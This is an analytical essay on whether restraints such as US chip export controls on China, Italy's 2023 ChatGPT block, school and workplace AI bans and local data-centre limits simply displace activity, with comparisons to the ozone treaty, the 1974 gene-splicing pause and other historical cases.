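A Chinese developer can use chips outside China by sending its data to a data centre in Malaysia, training a model there and downloading the result. This was generally legal until a new rule in November 2026. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian ServerNews article that relays a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign capacity available to China this way at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it came out a few weeks before the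 new rule.

The first reactions to the rule suggest that the rental business was real and depended on Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

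Renting chips abroad is an unusual kind of displacement because the activity stays within the American government's reach. For someone worried about what a Chinese developer could train this year, a rented chip in Malaysia is as dangerous as one in Shanghai. But American officials can inspect the data centre in Malaysia or cut it off, as they have now begun to do. Some of the customers they cut off will turn to Huawei, over which they have no such power.

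### Huawei's chips

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, designs the Ascend series, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. They are much weaker than Nvidia's current chips, and the 2026 output is equivalent to only about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error.

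Huawei depends heavily on foreign parts. When engineers took apart its leading 2025 chip, they found processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips contain high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers supplied, and that half use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips will probably remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because China can't buy the machines that print the densest circuits.

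The controls on memory and machines are therefore holding back the alternative that the controls on chips encourage. Export controls did not hold back foreign encryption in this way, because a programmer in any country could write it, or European satellite makers, because they could get every part they needed outside the United States.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent (range 3 to 12 percent) of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably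 inside. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap, because a country can spread its chips over many buildings. Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* says the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and argues that this lead is large enough to allow a slowdown.

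Export controls explain only part of the gap between Chinese and American AI developers. Chinese developers are also short of money, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba, one of the richest, plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

China's chip industry predates the American export controls of 2022. The Chinese government set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, and in 2015 it made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its industrial plan. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that domestic production had been under way for years before the AI boom. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. However, the American government began cutting Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019, so by 2022 the company was already determined to do without them, partly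 because of those earlier restrictions.

The 2022 controls brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them. Without the controls, few of them would have put up with Huawei's software, and Huawei would have had less money and fewer users to help improve it.

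### How much of the computing power came back

Adding up the three channels gives a rough idea of the displacement rate.

| Source of computing power for China, 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production (Epoch AI) | 880,000 |
| Chips rented abroad (ServerNews) | about 1,000,000 |
| Suspected smuggling, at $11 billion (Nanos and colleagues) | about 550,000 |
| Total | about 2.4 million |

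The total has to be compared with what Chinese companies would have bought from Nvidia in 2026 without the controls. China used to provide between a fifth and a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue. A fifth of the 2026 output would be 4.6 million, so the total would replace about half of the lost computing power. But American companies have since increased their spending so much that China's share might have shrunk to a tenth even without the controls. In that case, China would have bought 2.3 million, and the total would replace nearly all of the lost computing power, a displacement rate of about 1.

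Both figures are probably too high. Huawei would have made some chips anyway, and the number for rented chips is the total available, not just what was added in 2026. Unrecorded smuggling would push the rate back up. On balance, the controls have denied China substantial computing power, but much less than one would expect from the text of the rules.

Whether the controls backfired also depends on how harmful the displaced activity is. Gomes argues that it is harder to oversee, since restrictions drive developers from places where someone can audit their work to places where hardly anyone can. This is a real problem with smuggled chips, but the argument is much weaker for chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold openly in China, because American officials would have had little say over what happened to those either.

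### DeepSeek and the uses of scarcity

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American systems but cost much less. Gomes sees R1 as proof that export controls alone can't prevent the development of highly capable models. It is also the standard example of scarcity forcing engineers to be inventive, because DeepSeek found ways to train a large model with relatively few chips.

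R1 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appeared. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and that the US government restricted only in October 2023. The model was therefore a product of a gap in the controls as much as of scarcity. Costs were also falling quickly everywhere. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That drop came before R1 and mostly without any shortage of chips.

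More efficient methods also help the side with more chips. If a new method doubles what each chip can do and both countries adopt it, a seven-to-one lead is still seven to one. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. A shortage of chips would help China catch up only if its engineers kept finding methods that were useless to anyone with better hardware. Some laboratories may be doing such work. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, describes laboratories redesigning their models around the slow memory of Huawei's chips.

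DeepSeek seems to have moved part of its work to Huawei since then. According to the same comment, DeepSeek's V4 model supported Huawei chips from the day of its release, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed bulk orders for the chips within weeks. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but Hugging Face also reports that popular models have started to run on Chinese chips.

Answering users' questions is easier than training a leading model, which requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Hugging Face says Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well. The food delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

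Chinese developers have also saved computing power through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a better one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as three American sources that kept Chinese companies close to the leaders. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against all three at once. It is too soon to tell how well that will work.

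Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, and a witness quoted in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* told Congress it was about seven. That is a short lead for a country with seven or nine times China's computing capacity. It could mean that the controls have achieved little, or that China would have caught up without them, but we can't tell which from the length of the lead.

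### China restricts its own exports

China now has AI technology that it doesn't want to share. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or essential infrastructure. The draft also covers ways of designing AI chips with stacked or closely packed parts, which Huawei is using to make up for its less advanced circuits.

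AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it over the internet. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out.

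Chinese companies were able to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia because export controls treated exporting a technology differently from letting foreigners use it remotely. If the Chinese government, which makes the same distinction, later decides that remote use is also a risk, it will have a similar gap to close.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes China's draft export controls as routine and not aimed at any country. A government with valuable technology might well restrict its export without provocation, so the timing alone doesn't show that the draft is retaliation for American controls. Critics of the American controls fear that other countries will come to rely on Chinese chips and models. Chinese limits on exporting them would probably slow that down, and would give foreign customers the same reason to distrust a Chinese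 supplier that Chinese customers have to distrust Nvidia.

### Did the chip controls backfire?

Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues from an investor's point of view that the controls could backfire. They may have given Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon a large home market without Nvidia, which subsidies never could. Sales in that market pay for better chips, and frustrated customers help find bugs in the software. Once the software works, Chinese companies will have little reason to return to Nvidia, even if the United States drops the controls. Huawei could then sell complete systems to the rest of the world, and the American government would have lost both the revenue and the power to cut China off in a real emergency. Something similar happened with satellites, even though European companies had far less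 government support than Huawei has.

The argument that export controls protect Huawei's market conflicts with another complaint that the same people often make, that smugglers and foreign data centres have made the controls useless. Every Nvidia chip that reaches a Chinese developer by either route is a sale that Huawei didn't make, so the controls can protect Huawei's market well only if they keep a lot of chips out of China.

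Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei, which after four years of protection makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. It makes much of that with foreign parts that will soon run out. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, wants the controls tightened for that reason. The lost revenue has also mattered less to Nvidia than it did to satellite makers, because American cloud companies plan to spend about $650 billion this year and Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it can't sell to China.

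Both sides can accept nearly all of these figures. They disagree about how much the next few years matter compared with the decades after them, which data from the chip market cannot settle. If AI will transform military and economic power before about 2030, a large shortage of chips in China during those years matters far more than a strong Huawei in 2035. If AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, a few years' delay is worth little, and it matters more who builds the world's chips in 2040.

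So far the controls have not backfired. They have deprived China of a good deal of computing power, and the Chinese alternative they encouraged is still small and dependent on foreign parts. But the early years should look like this even if the controls eventually backfire. The warning signs would be Chinese factories producing high-bandwidth memory in bulk and Chinese developers choosing Huawei's chips when they could have had Nvidia's.

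## Bans on using AI and limits on data centres

Export controls restrict the chips that foreign companies can buy. Domestic restraints include blocking chatbots or forbidding people to use them, as some governments, employers and schools do, and refusing to host the data centres that AI runs on, as some towns do. These restraints are usually easier to get around than export controls. A blocked user may need only a phone to reach the chatbot, and a company that can't build in one town can apply to another.

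### Italy without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train ChatGPT, and objected that OpenAI didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later.

The block was sudden and affected only one country, which made it a *natural experiment*, an event that happens to divide people into affected and unaffected groups much as a researcher would. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered.

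The drop in output was only in releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a normal day about 2.4 percent of these users published a release, and the block cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included about 960 such Italians, so there were roughly 23 fewer releases over two days, counting at most one per person per day. Kreitmeir and Raschky made eight comparisons for those days, using four measures of activity and two groups of users, and this was the only one that clearly differed from zero.

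They replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which applies the same difference-in-differences method to more people and broader measures.

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | About 8,000 | About 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Main period after the block | Two working days | Four working days |
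| Main measure | Publishing a release | Doing any of several kinds of productive work |
| Result | Down about 50 percent for users with an organisation | No significant change overall |

The results differed by experience. Less experienced users, defined as those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to do some productive work in the first two days. Project owners also accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed fewer *issues* (bug reports and small tasks).

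When researchers test many outcomes, some will look significant by chance. After Kreitmeir and Raschky adjusted for this, the rise in accepted changes among less experienced users remained significant, but the experienced users' loss could easily have been due to chance. However, a separate comparison of people working on the same projects showed experienced users' output falling by about a fifth, so the loss may be real.

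One possible reason beginners did better without ChatGPT is that they had been spending hours on its bad advice. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted the beginners. Either way, the finding applies to the chatbot of early 2023. Coding models have improved so much since then that a block today would probably hurt programmers far more, beginners included.

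Italians also had ways around the block. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working. People could also try to reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location from websites by sending traffic through another country. On the first working day after the block began, Google searches about VPNs rose by an estimated 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entrances to a network that hides people's locations, rose by about 9 percent over the week. *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, by Pollicino and De Gregorio, mentions reports of a 400 percent surge in VPN downloads. These figures show that people tried to get around the block, but they don't give a displacement rate because they don't measure what share of ChatGPT's Italian users succeeded.

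The block is unlikely to have backfired on privacy. Users who got around it gave OpenAI much the same data as before, so total harm would have risen only if the block had attracted more users than it kept out. The block also gave the authority bargaining power. OpenAI agreed to explain how it used personal data and to let people exercise their rights over it, and the authority then suspended its order. Earlier talks might have made the block unnecessary, as Pollicino and De Gregorio think, but OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry.

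### Bans at work

Many employers forbid staff to use public chatbots because they fear leaks of confidential data. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Of those surveyed, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using prohibited AI tools.

Gartner's 69 percent figure is weak evidence that the bans fail. It combines organisations that only suspect banned use with those that have proof, and Gartner sells advice to companies worried about such risks. The figure also counts organisations, not employees. Suppose 400 people at a company use a chatbot, the company bans it, and 40 carry on in secret. The ban has stopped 90 percent of the users, but the company still counts towards the 69 percent.

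An employee who secretly keeps using AI after a ban may pose no more risk than before. Pasting a client's contract into a personal account exposes it about as much as it did before the ban. The harm per user rises if the ban takes away a company account that managers could monitor, or makes employees afraid to report mistakes. A company that offers an approved tool avoids most of this problem, because staff then have little reason to use forbidden ones.

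The Italian study is better evidence than the survey because it has a comparison group, though it concerns a national ban rather than an employer's. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own machines, so much of the evasion they detected was probably on private devices, where employers also have the most trouble enforcing a ban.

### Bans at school

New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, have now restricted AI twice. Both blocked ChatGPT within about two months of its release in November 2022, and both were moving towards a more permissive policy by August 2023, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

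On 2 September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles both announced new limits on students' use of generative AI for one school year. New York's moratorium covers students up to eighth grade, who number nearly 600,000, or two thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High school students can still use a few approved tools. Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on the district's devices. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that switching off generative AI for a whole district is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

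Nobody seems to have measured displacement from either policy. Students can still use a chatbot on a phone or at home, but many already did, so only the additional use counts as displacement. The New York City Public Schools page *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that generative AI makes it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves. If that is the harm, moving some of the use from school to home doesn't make it worse unless the school's version had better safeguards or a teacher watching.

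New York's policy would be fairly easy to study, because it treats eighth and ninth graders differently. Researchers could survey both groups about their use of AI at home and compare any changes with those in the same two grades in a city without a moratorium. They would need answers from before September 2026, though, and students may not admit to using a chatbot for homework.

### Restricting open-weight models

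Gomes makes a broader argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If governments restrict them without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to tools that are harder to monitor. The argument has four main premises:

- **Most countries can't build a replacement.** Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres and only 30 of those had the chips that AI needs.
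- **Users who lose access will look elsewhere.** The evidence includes chip smuggling, Gartner's survey, and the spread of programs such as Ollama that run models on an ordinary computer.
- **They will end up with less oversight.** A model on a home computer leaves no record with a cloud company, and a foreign provider may operate under weaker rules.
- **Restriction leaves the danger in place.** In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and also from a closed one, using OpenAI's own service for customising it. As few as ten training examples were enough, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

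The shortage of computing power is well documented, but the evidence that users would move is much weaker. None of it is about people who lost access to an open-weight model. Smugglers were evading controls on chips, Gartner asked about public chatbots, and Ollama became popular while such models were freely available.

The claim about lost oversight also depends on where people were running the model before. Someone who downloads an American model and runs it at home is already unmonitored, so switching to a Chinese one changes little. But oversight declines if a business that rented a model from a supervised cloud company starts running one on its own servers.

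Supporters of restriction mainly worry about misuse. Gomes accepts that the worry is well founded, and cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that training a model on a few dozen examples can remove its safeguards within minutes. Qi and colleagues showed that closed models have the same weakness. A company that hosts its model can still screen customisation requests, close accounts and fix the flaw for every user at once, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

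The displacement rate for all users may also be a poor estimate of the rate among those who misuse a model. Suppose 1,000 people use a model, ten of them to plan attacks. If a restriction sends 900 of the others to a foreign model but only two of the ten attackers find a substitute, the overall displacement rate is about 0.9, yet the restriction has stopped eight of the attackers. Attackers could also switch at a higher rate than other users, because they may be more determined.

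The effect of restricting a model depends on what other models are available. An attacker loses almost nothing if a foreign model is just as capable, but if the restricted model is far ahead, keeping it closed delays misuse until another developer releases something comparable. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities, and suggests pairing them with monitored cloud services at subsidised prices. These services would probably keep most ordinary users under some supervision but, as Gomes concedes, would not attract people who want to avoid supervision.

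### Singapore's moratorium and Johor's boom

If one town limits data centres, companies can build them in another and serve the same customers from there. The limit can move the noise, water use and demand for electricity without reducing the amount of computing.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much energy and the government had made climate commitments. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), the country had more than 70 in operation by 2021, with a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts. The moratorium ended in 2022, but tight limits remained. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* describes a cap of 60 megawatts a year on new capacity and an efficiency rule. For each unit of electricity that reaches its computers, a new data centre may use at most 0.3 units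 for cooling and everything else. Less than 2 percent of existing space was vacant, and prices rose. In 2024 the government announced at least 300 more megawatts of capacity.

Johor, the Malaysian state across the border from Singapore, had cheaper land and power. By February 2024 its data centres totalled more than 1,500 megawatts, most of it from the previous three years, according to DC Byte (2024), a market research firm. That total includes projects still planned or under construction. A property analyst quoted in The Edge Singapore put operating capacity at 200 megawatts, mostly taken by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Sea Group, a Singaporean internet company.

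In July 2026 the property consultancy JLL expected Johor's data centre capacity to grow eightfold, to 7,000 megawatts. The Reuters report *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026) calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the moratorium and values the gain at $35 billion.

The moratorium can't account for all of that. Singapore built most of its 1,000 megawatts over roughly a decade, or about 100 a year. At that rate it would have added 700 megawatts from 2019 to 2026, and at twice that rate, 1,400. Displaced demand from Singapore could therefore explain much of what Johor runs today, but no more than about a fifth of the 7,000 megawatts. The rest reflects the worldwide growth of AI, cheap land and power, and Chinese companies' demand for chips they could rent outside China.

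Many of the planned projects may never open, and forecasters disagree about which to count. Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, reports a regional pipeline of 6,000 megawatts, with the largest share in Malaysia. JLL expects more than that in Johor alone. On any of these counts, the region's capacity grew despite the moratorium. The moratorium may have delayed some projects while companies found sites and power in Johor.

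Moving a data centre abroad reduces Singapore's emissions but not necessarily the world's. Singapore generates nearly all of its electricity from gas, while Malaysia still burns a good deal of coal. If a megawatt-hour in Johor causes one and a half times as much carbon dioxide as one in Singapore, the moratorium raised total emissions if more than two thirds of the blocked capacity moved there. Such an increase is quite possible, though nobody has established what share moved. Johor now requires new projects to show where their electricity will come from, and increasingly expects it to be renewable, which should make later projects cleaner.

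So far, Johor's water problem looks smaller than the protests suggest. The state has approved 21.3 million litres a day for its 19 operating data centres, or 1.05 percent of its treated water (Berita Harian, *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus*, 2026). The operators had asked for 73.1 million litres, or about 3.6 percent (EconoTimes, *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output*, 2026). Officials blame drought for low water levels in the state's reservoirs. But the industry would need more water if it grew much larger, and even a small share of the state's supply can strain one district. Electricity is the bigger burden. Data centres could account for about 40 percent of Johor's demand by 2035, according to a forecast cited by Hsiao (*Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, 2026).

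In late 2025 the state of Johor banned two categories of data centre that needed as much as 50 million litres of water a day. One property analyst told Reuters that investment might start moving to other countries, and that enquiries about Thailand were already increasing. But one Chinese operator in Johor says the only water it uses is treated wastewater. A rule that leads companies to use less water reduces the harm even if they all stay.

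### American towns vote

On 3 November 2026, voters in the United States decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided with limits in 40. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. The results were less restrictive than the count suggests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists them by type:

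| Outcome | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved other binding limits, such as zoning or a required public vote | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected measures that favoured data centres | 13 |
| Rejected a limit (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Only 20 of the 41 measures imposed a ban or moratorium, and some of the partial bans apply just to large data centres. Seven of the 13 rejected measures were also non-binding. A company can wait out a six-month moratorium in Maine, or move from a town in Ohio to one that wants the tax revenue.

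If a data centre moves nearby after a town rejects it, the town avoids the noise, the buildings and perhaps the strain on its water supply, but its residents may still face higher electricity bills. Utilities often spread the cost of new power lines and plants over all their customers, so the residents may help pay for a data centre in the next county. Rules on who pays for grid connections would address this more directly than a local ban.

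The effect on total AI capacity is probably small so far, because developers have many other places to build. It could grow if enough towns with good grid connections refuse data centres, since sites with spare power are scarce. JLL estimates that 57 percent of data centre projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025. It lists residents' objections, slow grid connections and equipment supply among the causes, but does not separate their effects. The November votes took place only a month ago, so it is too early to tell how many of the blocked projects will move, shrink or be cancelled.

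## Restraint that held, and backfires that did not happen

People hear about restraints that failed much more often than about ones that worked. When a town turns down a data centre, for example, reporters are more likely to cover the outcome if the company builds it in the next county than if the company drops the project. A list of backfires therefore can't show how common backfires are.

Suppose governments impose 100 restraints and ten of them backfire. Journalists and researchers write about nine of the ten backfires but only five of the other 90 cases. Someone who relied on those 14 accounts would conclude that nearly two thirds of restraints backfire, when only a tenth do.

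The opposite bias can also occur, because a hidden failure looks like a success. For more than a decade, few outsiders knew how badly the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The best-known successes, like the best-known failures, are not a random sample, so they can show how restraint holds but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol began in 1987 with modest limits, requiring developed countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of three halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers. American industry insisted at the time that no acceptable substitutes existed.

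The treaty's members then tightened it several times. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that a two-thirds vote can bring a deadline forward, and the change binds every member six months later, including those that voted against it. By 1992 the members had turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by the end of 1995. OECD cites projections by Dutch and American researchers that skin cancer rates would have quadrupled by 2100 without any treaty. Under the 1987 text they would have doubled, and under the 1992 version they would peak about 10 percent above normal around 2060.

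The negotiators expected producers to move to countries outside the treaty, so they restricted trade with those countries. Under the amended trade rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members stopped buying the main CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990. From 1993 they also could not sell these chemicals to non-members or import refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing them from non-members. Members had also threatened in the treaty to block goods made with CFCs, such as electronics, but experts advised against this in 1993 because detecting the traces would have cost far more than it was worth.

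The threat of trade restrictions may have worked anyway. South Korea's production of these chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, largely to countries that had joined the treaty, and it joined in 1992. It had other reasons to join too, including the extra ten years that developing countries received to comply. Each new member also shrank the market outside the treaty, which gave the remaining countries more reason to join.

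India and China wanted money, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. It would have $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million once India and China joined. Membership then grew quickly. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

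Industry also had good substitutes, and some of the main CFC producers had invented them. DeSombre points out that American companies expected strict rules at home and preferred a treaty that bound their foreign competitors as well. Even these companies underestimated how easy the change would be. In 1989 Du Pont forecast that methods without fluorocarbons would replace 32 percent of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it raised the forecast to 49 percent. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year.

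The OECD's consumption figures allow a rough check on relocation. They cover 19 countries and the European Community, and weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. Between 1986 and 1994, twelve of the twenty cut consumption by a total of about 943,000 tonnes. The other eight increased theirs by about 59,000 tonnes, three quarters of it in China. Even if all that growth had been displaced from elsewhere, the displacement rate would have been about 6 percent. The true rate was probably lower, because many Chinese households were buying their first refrigerator.

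The Ozone Secretariat says the world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the American weather agency, attributes the greater ozone loss that year to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

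### Replacement gases that warm the climate

The treaty did displace some harm. Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which do at most about a ninth as much damage to ozone per tonne as CFC-11. Then they turned to HFCs, which do almost no damage to ozone, though some are powerful greenhouse gases.

The treaty also helped the climate, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. WMO estimates that its limits on ozone-depleting substances will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of the century. That estimate assumes that use would otherwise have grown by 3 to 3.5 percent a year, which WMO itself calls extreme. In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase down HFCs, the substitutes for CFCs, and this should avoid another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. Without such limits, HFCs would therefore have cancelled part of the treaty's climate benefit.

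The treaty's exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals has caused more trouble for the ozone layer. Officials assumed that this use would shrink and that only 0.5 percent of the chemicals would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent typically leaks. Part of the growth comes from making a newer generation of refrigerants to replace HFCs. If leaks continue at this rate, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine high above the middle latitudes will fall back to its 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. Ozone itself should recover sooner there, partly because, according to WMO, rising carbon dioxide cools the upper atmosphere and so increases ozone.

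The members have dealt with these leaks more slowly than they dealt with CFCs. Emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants, are up to eight times higher than expected. At their November 2026 meeting, the members encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more research, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on further measures against illegal trade.

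### The pause on gene splicing

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments.

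There is no record of anyone breaking the pause or moving abroad to escape it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of their leaders knew one another, and they had plenty of other work to do for seven months. No company was yet close to selling a product.

Some work did move after American officials turned the Asilomar advice into stricter rules in 1976. The rules required a laboratory with the highest level of containment for cloning the human insulin gene, so in 1978 a Harvard team took its attempt to Porton Down, a British military research centre, where the experiment was safer. The company Genentech avoided that requirement by building the gene from chemicals, and succeeded first.

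The pause probably prevented little harm, since later research found these experiments much less dangerous than Berg and his colleagues had feared. Officials began to relax the rules within a few years. The pause also covered only open science, so the Soviet military, which wanted the same techniques for its secret weapons programme, had no reason to wait.

### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep and the only lamb from 277 attempts, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, the use of a cloned embryo to produce a child. The United States has no federal ban, though the Food and Drug Administration says nobody may try it without permission.

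At least one group looked for a way around the restrictions. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, said it would work abroad after American officials inspected its laboratory in 2001. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl, but never produced a DNA test as proof. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child. A secret birth is possible, since a clone would look like any other baby.

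Of the three conditions that O'Brien-Udry and Pratt set for relocation, human cloning most clearly lacks a high return. Couples who can't conceive have safer options, such as donated eggs or sperm, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves. The failure rate is also a strong deterrent. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies.

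It is hard to tell how much the laws contributed to this abstention. Companies clone pet dogs for around $50,000, so a trade can develop where there are customers and the law allows it. But pet owners accept losses among surrogate dogs that no clinic could justify among women.

### Lead in petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop it from igniting too early in the engine. Lead from exhaust damages children's brains and contributes to heart disease in adults. American regulators started to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, other countries followed, and in 2021 Algeria became the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Average blood lead among Americans fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United Nations Environment Programme uses a modelled estimate to credit the worldwide phase-out with preventing 1.2 million early deaths a year.

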